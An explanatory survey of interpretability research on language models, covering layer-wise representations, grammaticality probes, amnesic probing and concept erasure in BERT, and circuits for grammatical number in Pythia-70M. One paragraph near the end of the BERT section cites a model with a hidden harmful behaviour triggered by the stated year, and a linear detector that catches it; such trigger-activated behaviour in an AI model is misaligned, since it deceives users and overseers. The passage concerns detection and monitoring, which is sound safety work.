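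similarity = 1 − (*a* + *b*) / *N*

Here *a* is the average rank, among the partners, of pairs that are nearest neighbours among the originals, and *b* is the average rank, among the originals, of pairs that are nearest neighbours among the partners. Unrelated sets score 0 and sets with matching neighbourhoods score about 1. With 2,000 sentences, a similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an average rank of 300, compared with 1,000 by chance.

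Sentences with the same pattern had similarity scores above 0.7 at every layer of DeepSeek-V3. Scores for paraphrases were low in the early layers, high in the central ones and lower again at the last. The results for Qwen2-7b were much the same. In Gemma3-12b, the similarity of paraphrases peaked much earlier and then dipped, so the layers where meaning is strongest differ between models.

The results also depend on how one combines the token vectors. The 0.7 comes from joining the vectors of the last few tokens end to end, which preserves word order. Averaging them discards word order, which lowered the similarity between sentences with the same pattern but raised it between paraphrases. In informal trials, using only the last token, as the neurolinguistic probe does, gave similar trends with a weaker signal.

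The pattern average and the translation average for the same sentence barely overlap in direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means the same direction. Removing the pattern average from Qwen2-7b cut a probe's accuracy at naming the pattern from 0.82 to 0.01, which is chance among 96 patterns. Removing the translation average cut the share of paraphrases found in the top three from 0.91 to 0.66. In Gemma3-12b, the same removals cut these figures from 0.86 to 0.01 and from 0.55 to 0.42. The layers overlap much more than the directions do, since grammatical similarity is still high in the layers where meaning peaks.

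One control weakens the result for the middle layers. When the researchers joined the tokens end to end, removing the average of an unrelated pattern had a particularly strong effect in those layers. They leave the explanation to future work. Part-of-speech patterns also capture only a limited part of grammar. A reader could recover most of such a pattern one word at a time, so a high score in the first layers does not show that the model represents how the words fit together.

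### Ungrammatical or merely improbable

A probe for grammatical errors might only track how probable a sentence is. Grammatical sentences are often more probable than ungrammatical ones, but not always. People often make errors like "The key to the cabinets are on the table", which are probably more common than a grammatical sentence about a key too rusty to fit its keyhole. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models encode grammaticality separately from probability.

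They took 50,000 sentences from newspaper text and books, none of them from a grammar benchmark, and corrupted a copy of each by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words or shuffling five neighbouring ones. They then trained a linear probe to distinguish the originals from the corrupted copies, again using the last token. In a sample, Claude Opus 4.6 labelled about 94 percent of the corrupted sentences unacceptable.

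Wang and colleagues applied this probe to BLiMP and two other English benchmarks in six base models with one to nine billion parameters. They compared it with the average log-probability per token. The table gives the range across the six models, including the 95 percent confidence intervals. AUC is the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one, so guessing gives 0.5.

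| Benchmark | Measure | Probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, in pairs | accuracy | 0.75–0.80 | 0.80–0.88 |
| BLiMP, single sentences | AUC | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
| CoLA | AUC | 0.62–0.70 | 0.74–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym | AUC | 0.49–0.56 | 0.55–0.71 |

The probe's advantage is larger for single sentences than for pairs. The two sentences in a pair share almost all their words, so the error is usually the reason one is less probable. Differences in probability between unrelated sentences also depend on length, rare words and unusual subject matter.

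The probe's advantage over probability varies by grammatical phenomenon. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe raised accuracy from 0.82 to 0.94 on subject-verb agreement and from 0.72 to 0.82 on the objects that verbs take. On ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out repeated words, probability was more accurate than the probe in all six models.

Probe scores and log-probabilities were weakly to moderately correlated, at 0.09 to 0.47 depending on the model and benchmark. Giving the probe the log-probability as an extra input did not consistently improve its performance. The representations do encode probability, since another linear probe could predict much of its variation (*R*² of 0.51 to 0.73). They therefore seem to encode both grammaticality and probability, and the grammaticality probe relies on something other than probability alone.

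Wang and colleagues also tested the probe on pairs in which both sentences are grammatical but one is less plausible, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The probe did substantially worse than probability on these pairs. A probe that responded to anything odd should have done well, so the result supports the claim that this one mainly detects grammatical errors. It may still be somewhat sensitive to plausibility, since the researchers acknowledge that some of the corrupted training sentences may be implausible rather than ungrammatical.

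The English-trained probe also beat probability on most benchmarks in Swedish, Dutch, Italian, Russian, Japanese and Chinese. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, it reached an AUC of 0.83 on Swedish sentences, compared with 0.66 for probability. The probe therefore detects something that is not tied to English word forms.

### Are grammar and knowledge equally hard to test?

The claim that models encode grammar better than general knowledge assumes that the two sets of tasks are comparable, and there is good reason to doubt that they are. A grammatical task tests one rule, or a few related ones, in thousands of sentences. A probe that has learned how an agreement error affects a model's representation can therefore detect the same kind of error in other sentences. A conceptual task has no such rule, so knowing that cups don't add air to mixtures doesn't help decide whether gorillas have flat tails.

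The difficulty of the conceptual tasks also depends on how the designers chose the wrong answers. In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, models scored much higher when the wrong answer was random than when it resembled the right one. With only random pairs, the gap between grammar and concept scores would have been smaller. The researchers acknowledge that four kinds of relation are too coarse and call for more detailed data. Human scores on both sets would show whether people also find the conceptual pairs harder.

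### Surface cues in the grammatical pairs

Some grammatical pairs can be solved from their words alone. *Decoding Probing* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, tested the BLiMP pairs with GloVe, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever its context. The researchers averaged the vectors in each sentence, which discards word order. This method still scored above 0.9 on 26 of the 67 BLiMP tasks. In one quantifier pair, for example, the acceptable sentence contains "fewer than" and the unacceptable one "at most", so a classifier can tell them apart by the phrase without learning the rule. The correction for random vectors does not remove this advantage, because random vectors contain no information about the words.

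He et al. dropped those 26 tasks from the rest of their analysis. GPT-2 XL still encoded the remaining tasks, mostly within the first third of its 48 layers, so surface cues do not explain all of the result.

The later study has a similar problem with its ellipsis task, which the probe could solve at layer 0, before the model had combined any words. In the BLiMP example, the acceptable sentence ends in "a few" and the unacceptable one in "a few important", so the last word is enough to tell them apart.

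The probe trained on corrupted text is an independent check because it never learned BLiMP's cues. In Llama-3.1-8B, its accuracy was lowest for the limits on moving question words (0.74), quantifiers (0.75) and ellipsis (0.78). Quantifiers and ellipsis are also the two areas where GloVe did notably well, so high scores there probably depend a good deal on the benchmark's wording.

Other evidence supports the grammar scores. The same probe reached 0.98 on agreement between determiners and nouns. When Wang and colleagues reversed the procedure and trained a probe on BLiMP, it distinguished original sentences from corrupted ones with an AUC of at least 0.97 in every model. Cues specific to BLiMP are unlikely to explain that result. The grammar scores in the neurolinguistic comparison may be somewhat too high, but models do encode grammar.

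### What a linear probe can miss

A linear probe on the last token can detect a false statement only if the model represents the sentence as false by that point. A model might encode what whisks do, and use that knowledge to answer a question, without computing whether every sentence it processes is true. A low conceptual score is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is missing.

The probability test needs no classifier and produced similar scores on concepts, which gives some reason to think that the probe is not the main problem. The researchers in the neurolinguistic study describe the random-vector correction as a way to separate the model's performance from the classifier's. The correction accounts for a probe that scores too high by chance, but not for one that is too simple to find what a model encodes.

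Acevedo and colleagues think their linear method probably captures only part of syntax and meaning. Wang and colleagues note that non-linear probes can recover more, but they use a linear probe, as most earlier work does. Testing both kinds of probe on both kinds of pair would show whether the gap narrows. However, a more flexible probe could also learn more of the task by itself, and its success would not show that the model uses the information.

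### Which layers encode grammar and which encode knowledge

The claim that models encode grammar earlier partly follows from the claim that they encode it better. The saturation layer is measured relative to each task's peak, so a task that a probe can solve from the last word saturates at layer 0 and lowers the average saturation layer for grammar.

With the 26 easy tasks removed, GPT-2 XL needed about 14 layers for syntax, 16 for morphology and 20 for the syntax-semantics interface. The tasks closest to meaning still needed the most layers, which supports the proposed order. But tasks with more complex sentences also needed more layers (correlation 0.58), so a fair comparison of grammar with concepts would have to match sentence structure as well.

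The grammaticality probe worked best in the middle of most models, at layer 11 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 18 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B. Paraphrases are also most similar in the central layers of DeepSeek-V3. Parts of speech can be read at every depth, but detecting an error requires context and peaks at roughly the same depth as meaning. These results fit a gradual build-up of information better than a division into grammatical layers followed by conceptual ones.

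The order in which grammar and meaning appear across a model's layers is also distinct from the order in which the model learns them. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* says that models learn grammar before meaning, unlike children, who typically acquire concepts first. Its measurements come from fully trained models, so they cannot establish what the models learned first.

Acevedo and colleagues have more direct evidence from Pythia-6.9b, a model whose developers published copies saved during training. Very early in training, the pattern averages accounted for up to about half of the squared length of its sentence vectors, with a surge by step 512 of 143,000. The share for meaning grew later and more slowly. However, the averages for meaning come from translations into six languages that Pythia does not officially support, so part of the delay may reflect the time the model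 took to learn those languages.

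## Part of speech in BERT: readable, but is it used?

A linear probe can identify a word's part of speech from the vectors in BERT's final layer about 92 percent of the time, choosing among twelve coarse tags such as noun, verb and determiner. Always guessing the most common tag would be right 32 percent of the time. BERT therefore encodes part of speech, but it may not use that information to predict words, which is what it was trained to do. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a representation can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

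### What a probe can learn by itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same at every occurrence, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. The table shows results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT.

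| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally good at the real task, but the second can memorise almost any set of tags, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also reverse the ranking of layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6) than on the first, but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the higher accuracy on the first layer may come from easier access to each word's identity.

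Control tasks have their own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in a control task, which makes the task unlike natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) found that accuracy on random tags also depends on the model. A linear probe scored 49 percent on these tags with GPT-2's representations, but only 36 percent after the researchers reset GPT-2's parameters to random values. A control task is still a useful check on whether a model encodes a property.

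### How amnesic probing works

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by making BERT "forget" a property. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run annotated sentences through BERT and train a linear probe to predict the property from each word's vector.
2. Project every vector onto the space that the probe cannot see, which removes the directions the probe relied on.
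3. Train a new probe on the projected vectors, and repeat until a new probe does no better than guessing the commonest label.
4. Pass the final vectors to the part of BERT that predicts words, and compare its accuracy with the original.

The first three steps are a method called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out* as a way to remove protected attributes from representations. For a probe with two labels, each projection is the operation that Acevedo and colleagues applied to DeepSeek-V3, with the probe's direction *w* in place of an average:

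*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*w* / |*w*|²) *w*

Here *h* is the word's vector. After the projection, *h*′·*w* is zero for every word, so the probe gives all of them the same score.

Suppose that BERT's vectors had two numbers instead of 768, and that the probe had to tell two nouns from two verbs.

| Word | Original | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| lake (noun) | (5, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
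| city (noun) | (15, 10) | (0, 10) | (0, 0) |
| eat (verb) | (−5, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| bring (verb) | (−15, −10) | (0, −10) | (0, 0) |

A probe that looks for the widest gap between the classes uses only the first number, so *w* = (1, 0). For "city", *h*·*w* is 15 and |*w*|² is 1, so removing *w* gives (15, 10) − 15·(1, 0) = (0, 10). The second number still separates "city" from "bring", so a new probe does better than chance with *w* = (0, 1). Removing that direction as well leaves all four words at (0, 0). No probe can now tell nouns from verbs, or "lake" from "city", even though the difference between those two nouns had nothing to do with part of speech.

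### Two controls

Damaging a representation in almost any way can make predictions worse, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions and measured the loss again. Removing the property is evidence that BERT uses it only if predictions get worse than they do when random directions are removed.

In the other control, the researchers attached a short code for the correct label to each cleaned vector and retrained the word-prediction layer, leaving the rest of BERT unchanged. If accuracy recovers, the missing label can account for the loss. This control somewhat favors that conclusion, because retraining with the labels also raised accuracy by three to four points on intact vectors.

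### Results for six properties

Dependency labels mark a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object. The fine part-of-speech set has 45 tags, and the coarse set has 12. Entity type separates the names of people, places, organisations and so on. BERT received each sentence intact, so it only had to reproduce a word already in its input, which it did 94 percent of the time. The losses in the table are in percentage points.

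| Property | Commonest label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Loss in word prediction | Loss, random directions | Word accuracy, label given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dependency label | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 87.1 | 81.8 | 73.8 |
| part of speech, fine | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 81.8 | 37.7 | 92.7 |
| part of speech, coarse | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 32.2 | 4.5 | 97.3 |
| entity type | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 10.9 | 1.4 | 96.1 |
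| start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | none (gain of 0.2) | 0.3 | 97.0 |
| end of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | none (gain of 0.3) | 0.1 | 96.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of information that BERT encodes but doesn't use at this point. A probe finds them far more often than guessing would, yet removing them slightly improved word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries earlier. When they hid each word and removed boundary information from one layer at a time, removing phrase starts reduced accuracy most in layers 5 and 7, and removing phrase ends did so in layer 6, though the losses were small.

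Across the six properties, probe accuracy and loss in word prediction had a rank correlation of only about 0.09. Six properties are too few to establish that the two are unrelated, and the losses are hard to compare because the number of directions removed ranged from 22 to 738.

Entity type is the closest of the six to a concept. Whether a name refers to a person or a place doesn't change when a sentence is made passive or translated from English into Portuguese. Removing entity type lowered BERT's score by 10.9 points, compared with 1.4 for removing random directions, so BERT does seem to use it. Capital letters can't explain the result, because this version of BERT ignores them. But the labels also separate names from all other words, which is close to the grammatical distinction between proper nouns and everything else. The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop comes from no longer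 distinguishing people from places and how much from no longer distinguishing names from other words.

### Which words suffer

A stricter test hides the word, so BERT has to predict it from context, as it did in training. Removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered accuracy from 57 percent to 33 percent, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 55 percent.

The errors were what one would expect from a model that had lost grammatical information. Accuracy fell from 82 to 17 percent on determiners and from 78 to 4 percent on conjunctions, but only from 43 to 34 percent on nouns. In one set of examples, BERT predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a". Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb in 200 cases before the removal and 3,982 after.

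A plausible reason for the difference is that English has few determiners but thousands of nouns. Knowing that the next word is a determiner therefore narrows the choice much more than knowing that it is a noun, and predicting which noun depends mostly on what the sentence is about.

### Why the method removed too much

The dependency result is much weaker than the 87-point loss suggests. The method removed 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, and removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage.

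Removing far fewer directions should have been enough. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues proved in *LEACE* (2023) that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean vector. This holds for any convex loss, which includes the usual training losses. With *k* classes, the differences between the means span at most *k* − 1 directions, so erasing the 41 dependency labels requires removing at most 40.

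INLP removes the directions that a trained classifier happens to use, rather than targeting the class means. This often leaves some difference between the classes for the next classifier to find. Each round can remove as many directions as there are labels. After several rounds, the directions become less and less related to the property (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*).

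Mean projection removes the difference in means directly. For each class it takes the direction

*w* = (mean of the class) − (mean of all the other words)

and projects all these directions out at once. In the example above, the nouns average (10, 5) and the verbs (−10, −5), so *w* points along (2, 1). Projecting it out sends "lake" and "bring" to (1, −2), and "city" and "eat" to (−1, 2). The nouns and the verbs now occupy the same two points, so no classifier can separate them, but "lake" and "city" are still different. One projection has done what took INLP two, and it has kept information that INLP destroyed.

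LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, also makes the means equal, and among all linear edits that do so it changes the vectors least on average. Its formula is

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *μ*)

Here *μ* is the mean of all vectors, and *W* rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. *P* keeps only the directions that correlate with the label, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts the result, which is the part of *x* that a linear classifier could use.

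In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues had already compared mean projection with 35 rounds of INLP for removing gender from word vectors. A single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as INLP did, and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours. LEACE is still used, for example as the main removal method in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026).

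### The 2025 re-test

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated amnesic probing on BERT with all three methods. The table gives word-prediction accuracy after removing the property, followed by accuracy after removing the same number of random directions. Accuracy before any removal was 94.1.

| Method | Dependency label | Part of speech, fine | Part of speech, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, 2020 | 7.1 / 12.3 | 12.3 / 56.5 | 61.9 / 89.7 |
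| INLP, repeated | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

In the repeated INLP runs, removing random directions did more damage than removing the directions for dependency labels or fine part of speech, so those two results no longer count as evidence that BERT uses these features. The outcome for fine part of speech depends on chance. This time INLP ran for more rounds and removed 765 directions instead of 585, which left little of the vector whether the directions were random or chosen by INLP.

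Mean projection and LEACE removed only 41 directions for dependency labels, 45 for fine part of speech and 12 for coarse part of speech. Removing the same number of random directions barely affected BERT, but removing the properties still lowered its accuracy. Giving the labels back raised accuracy to about 97 percent in every case. The results were similar when BERT had to predict hidden words. In that test, LEACE lowered accuracy from 57 percent to 48 percent when it removed dependency labels, 38 percent for fine part of speech and 50 percent for coarse.

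The main conclusion that BERT uses all three properties to predict words therefore still holds, but the effects are much smaller. With LEACE, the loss for dependency labels falls from 87 points to 7, and the loss for coarse part of speech falls from 32 to 4. The order also changes, and fine part of speech now matters most. This is partly because fine tags contain most of the information in the coarse tags, plus more.

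Mean projection causes larger losses than LEACE, although probes do about equally badly after either. Some of the extra loss probably comes from removing information other than part of speech, so the LEACE figures are the safer estimate. Both methods mainly affect determiners, conjunctions and pronouns, but the percentages for individual word classes seem to be based on very few words.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not re-test entity type or phrase boundaries because the data were unavailable. They also say that INLP gave no clear results for either property. That is true of phrase boundaries, but in the original experiment, removing entity type caused nearly eight times the loss that removing random directions did. Entity type is the only property in BERT with a result that comes close to showing a concept, and that result still depends on INLP, which exaggerated the results for the other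 properties.

### Removing the same properties from other models

GPT-2 offers some independent evidence on entity type. The model has 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words. For each property, Li and colleagues looked for the 96 heads that matter most for reading it, then removed those heads and measured how much the loss on ordinary text increased.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Increase in loss |
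|---|---|---|
| part of speech | 94.3 | 3.79 |
| entity type | 93.8 | 4.22 |
| which expressions refer to the same thing | 90.5 | 3.97 |
| phrase type | 86.7 | 3.75 |
| semantic role | 85.5 | 3.62 |
| random heads | | 3.52 |

Part of speech was the easiest to read, but removing the heads for entity type did the most harm. The differences in harm between features are small compared with the harm from removing any 96 heads, and any two sets of 96 must share at least 48. The experiment therefore only weakly supports the finding that BERT uses entity type.

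The evidence on part of speech is stronger in larger models. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove part of speech at every layer of LLaMA and Pythia models, so that later layers could not easily rebuild what earlier ones had lost. In LLaMA 30B, the prediction loss rose from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.62. In Pythia 12B it rose from 0.62 to 3.20, worse than the 2.66 a model could achieve from word frequencies alone. A model that had lost only part of speech should not do worse than that, so the intervention probably disrupted other computations. An older removal method produced even larger losses in all seven models, and the researchers note that it would have made part of speech look more important than it is.

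### Part of speech stored word by word

All these methods remove what nouns have in common and what verbs have in common. But Houghton and colleagues found that models also encode part of speech word by word. They studied three Pythia models, trained on about 300 billion tokens, and three OPT-BabyLM models, trained repeatedly on 100 million words of the kind available to children.

They took 78 word forms that occur both as nouns and as verbs, and 49 nouns that occur both as subjects and as objects. For each word *i* in each class *c*, they averaged its vectors over many sentences and split the average into four parts:

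*M*(*i*, *c*) = *μ* + *α*(*i*) + *β*(*c*) + *γ*(*i*, *c*)

*μ* is the overall mean, *α* is what the word has in both classes, *β* is what all words in the class share, and *γ* is the remainder. Suppose one number in the vector averages 7 for the noun "walk", 1 for the verb "walk", 3 for the noun "run" and 1 for the verb "run". The overall mean *μ* is 3. "Walk" averages 4, so its *α* is 1, and nouns average 5, so their *β* is 2. For the noun "walk", *μ*, *α* and *β* add up to 6, and the remaining 1 is *γ*, which is specific to "walk" as a noun.

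The researchers computed each part on two halves of the data and counted only what the halves had in common, so that chance differences between sentences would not inflate *γ*. The table gives each part's share of the total at the final layer, leaving out *μ* and variation between sentences.

| Category | Word | Class | Word in that class |
|---|---|---|---|
| noun or verb | 66–84% | 5–10% | 10–25% |
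| subject or object | 83–90% | 4–8% | 5–9% |

For nouns and verbs, the word-specific part of the representation is larger than the part shared by the whole class. Grammatical role is less tied to particular words. A probe could still tell subject from object after the word-specific part and the shared class direction were removed, with 84 percent accuracy in the largest Pythia model and 80 percent in the largest OPT-BabyLM model.

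The preceding words could account for only 8 to 21 percent of the word-specific part. A model can also encode a word-specific distinction that its training data never required. Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial language in which words had no class-specific behaviour, and many of the networks still developed a small word-specific part.

Houghton and colleagues did not remove any of these parts while a model was predicting text, so their results are about how part of speech is encoded, not whether the model uses it. They still matter for interpreting the removal experiments, because if BERT also stores part of speech word by word, removing the shared directions leaves some of that information in place. The losses may then understate how much BERT relies on part of speech.

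A property can also take up little of a representation and still matter a great deal. In Pythia 1.4B, the shared difference between nouns and verbs accounts for only 2.4 percent of the variation between tokens at the final layer. Yet when Belrose and colleagues, using a different set of tags, removed part of speech from every layer of the same model, its loss rose from 0.70 to 2.25 bits per byte.

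### Evidence of encoding and evidence of use

The same standard applies to concepts. A probe that reads "place" from the vector for "Lisbon" does not show that the model would answer differently without that information. Similarly, some latents mark plural nouns without affecting the verb.

Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged performance after a property is removed does not prove that the model makes no use of it, because the model may hold a second copy or reach the same answer another way. They describe a complementary test, in which researchers take the part of one input's representation that a probe has linked to the property and insert it into the representation of an input that lacks the property. If the output shifts towards the property, the model uses something in that part. Such interventions can still have side effects, as steering often does.

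Evidence that a model encodes a feature is enough when the aim is only to detect that feature. Barez and colleagues cite work on a model with a hidden harmful behaviour that is switched on by a trigger, such as a prompt giving the year as 2024 instead of 2023. A simple linear detector separated triggered from normal inputs almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.99. The detector can be used for monitoring even if the model never uses the direction the detector reads. An engineer who wanted to disable the behaviour by removing that direction would first have to show that the model depends on it.

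## Grammatical number from noun to verb

Removing a property from a model can show that the model relies on it, but not how the information gets from the word that carries it to the word it affects. In "The men in the park are", the plural noun "men" has to affect the form of the verb, though three words separate them. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) traces this path through Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters and six layers and is small enough to search far more thoroughly than most models.

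Each layer of Pythia-70M has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, or MLP, which works on each token separately. Both add their output to a token's representation. This representation starts as a vector from a lookup table, the embedding. A second table at the end, the unembedding, has one vector for every token the model could write next. The model scores each candidate by the dot product of its vector with the last token's final representation.

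### The five steps

Before searching, Solinsky and Pakhomov set out how a model could arrive at "are" rather than "is":

1. The representation of "men" contains a signal for plural number, probably from the embedding onwards, because "men" is plural in almost any sentence.
2. An attention head reads this signal into its value vector for "men", which holds whatever the head can pass on from that token.
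3. A match between "men" and "park" identifies "men" as the subject, and the head copies the value vector to "park", the last token.
4. The head's output weights turn the noun's number into a signal for a plural verb.
5. The unembedding vectors of "are", "have" and "do" contain the same signal, so their scores rise above those of "is", "has" and "does".

The copying in step 3 is a weighted sum. For the last token, the head computes

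*o* = *a*₁·*v*₁ + *a*₂·*v*₂ + …

Each *v* is the value vector of one token, and the weights *a* add up to 1. If "men" has a weight of 0.6, most of what arrives at "park" comes from "men".

### Sentences and verbs

Solinsky and Pakhomov trained SAEs on the output of every attention and MLP part, rather than on the running total, to tell which part added a signal. They also trained SAEs on the two tables. Their sentences come in pairs that differ only in the number of one noun, and each sentence stops just before the verb.

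| Collection | Example | The verb agrees with |
|---|---|---|
| prepositional phrase | The men in the park | men |
| relative clause | The dogs that the woman sees | dogs |
| inside the relative clause | The boys that the mother | mother |
| long relative clause (200 pairs) | The birds that he's out in the woods looking for | birds |

In three of the four collections, other words come between the subject and its verb. In the fourth, the subject is the last token, but an earlier noun can interfere.

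Many studies of agreement compare the probabilities of "is" and "are". This comparison doesn't isolate number, because both words also form the progressive, as in "are playing". "Has" and "have" pose a similar problem because they form the perfect, as in "have left". If a latent changes the relative probabilities of "is" and "are" but not those of "grows" and "grow", it may have more to do with the progressive than with number. Solinsky and Pakhomov therefore used 367 pairs of verbs, excluding verbs that the model splits into several tokens and words such as "houses" that are often nouns.

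For each pair, they took the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

ln( *P*(singular form) / *P*(plural form) )

If "is" has a probability of 0.20 and "are" has 0.02, the natural logarithm of their ratio is about 2.3. Without the logarithm, "is", "has" and "does" would outweigh all the other verbs. The total score, *B*, gives more weight to verbs that are likely in the sentence. Rare verbs are unreliable. For example, after "The dogs that the cat sees", Pythia-70M gives "shoots" a slightly higher probability than "shoot", though both are below 0.0001.

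### Swapping the plural

To find candidates, the researchers looked for latents whose activations barely overlapped between singular and plural sentences. They then set each latent on the noun to the value it has in the other sentence of the pair and recomputed *B*. The strength of the latent is the share of the gap between the two sentences that this swap closes:

strength = (*B* after the swap − *B* before) / (*B* of the other sentence − *B* before)

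Suppose *B* is 2 for "The man in the park" and −2 for "The men in the park". If removing one plural latent from "men" raises *B* from −2 to 0.5, the strength is 2.5 / 4, or about 0.63. A strength of 1 means that removing the latent gives the plural sentence the same score as the singular one.

The table gives the embedding latent with the largest effect in each model. The first figure is the strength of removing the plural from a plural noun, and the second is the strength of adding it to a singular one.

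| Model | Prepositional phrase | Relative clause | Inside the relative clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.64 / 0.21 | 0.74 / 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.47 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.26 | 1.10 / 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 / 0.67 | 0.46 / 0.69 | 0.88 / 0.96 |

One latent out of thousands can therefore account for much of the choice between singular and plural verbs. In Pythia-70M and Gemma, removing the plural has about two to four times the effect of adding it, while in Llama adding it has the larger effect.

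Pythia-70M has eight embedding latents with a strength of at least 0.2 in the relative-clause sentences. Their strengths add up to 3.6, where 1 is a complete switch, so their effects must overlap a great deal. Gemma has three such latents for the same sentences and Llama has two. Solinsky and Pakhomov find this encouraging for studying larger models, but three models with separately trained SAEs are weak evidence of a trend.

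To save computation, researchers often replace a full swap with the slope of *B* with respect to a latent, which estimates the effect of a tiny change. In Pythia-70M, this shortcut found only one of three plural latents in the sentences where the verb belongs to the relative clause, although the other two had strong effects when tested directly. The shortcut also failed in the larger models, so the researchers tested every embedding latent in them, 16,384 in Gemma and 32,768 in Llama.

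### How far the five steps hold

The first step holds for plurals, and the evidence for the second is also fairly good. In the relative-clause sentences, a single latent in one head's value vector accounted for more than half the effect in about 54 percent of the links between latents.

Step 3 holds only in part. The plural does move from the subject to the last token, and one head passes on 56 percent of the signal between the main plural-noun latent and the main plural-verb latent. But the researchers could not find the signal that identifies the subject. They removed each of 1,024 latents from the vector that determines where this head attends, and 11.0 percent of the removals weakened the link by more than half, compared with 11.6 percent for random directions. This gap is serious because finding the subject is the part of the task that depends most on sentence structure.

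The last two steps hold in Pythia-70M, where attention latents in the final layer promote plural verbs in general. For Gemma and Llama, the reported results connect the noun's embedding directly to the choice of verb, so the evidence for the steps in between comes only from Pythia-70M, the smallest model.

Pythia-70M also has two routes for passing on the subject's number, while the hypothesis had only one. The direct route goes straight from the subject to the last token. The indirect route passes through the word right after the subject, such as "that". At that word, a singular latent normally suppresses a plural-verb latent in the fifth layer, but a plural subject weakens the singular latent.

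The indirect route causes errors. When the main subject is plural, the plural-verb latent appears on every token of the relative clause. In "The boys that the mother", the next verb should agree with "mother", but the plural from "boys" has spread to that token too. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed this latent from the last token, much of the interference disappeared. A plural main subject also disrupts a singular verb more than a singular main subject disrupts a plural verb, which fits a route that mostly promotes plurals.

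### Is the singular only the absence of a plural?

A model could represent number with a binary code, in which singular and plural each have a mark, or with a privative code, in which only one has a mark and its absence means the other. The spelling of English nouns is mostly privative. For example, the plural "dogs" is marked with an "s", and the singular "dog" has no mark.

Solinsky and Pakhomov expected to find latents for singular nouns, but in Pythia-70M they found them only for the long sentences. In the three shorter collections, every embedding latent that mattered in any of the three models marked the plural, except one in Llama. They conclude that the models treat the singular as the default. Research on people has reached similar conclusions, and Solinsky and Pakhomov cite brain studies in which plural nouns produced more activity than singular ones. They suspect the asymmetry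 comes from language itself, not from the kind of system that learns it.

The SAE may exaggerate the pattern. It has to describe each vector with few latents, while its constant term can cover whatever is typical of the vocabulary. If singular is the usual case, an SAE can use one fewer latent by leaving singular unmarked, even if the model represents both values. The stronger effect of removing the plural would be separate evidence for a privative code, but this effect does not appear in Llama.

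Unlike nouns, verbs have separate singular and plural latents in the unembedding. The singular is still the default, since the singular-verb latent is active unless something suppresses it. In Pythia-70M, suppressing that latent is the main effect of a plural noun.

An earlier paper, *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024), found a two-sided code for subject number in Gemma 2B, an older model than the Gemma in the table. One attention head writes the subject's number along a single direction, and a neuron in the same layer reads that direction. The neuron takes positive values after plural subjects, promoting "are" and "were", and negative values after singular subjects, promoting "is" and "was". The privative claim is therefore safest when limited to nouns.

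### Latents that are not purely about number

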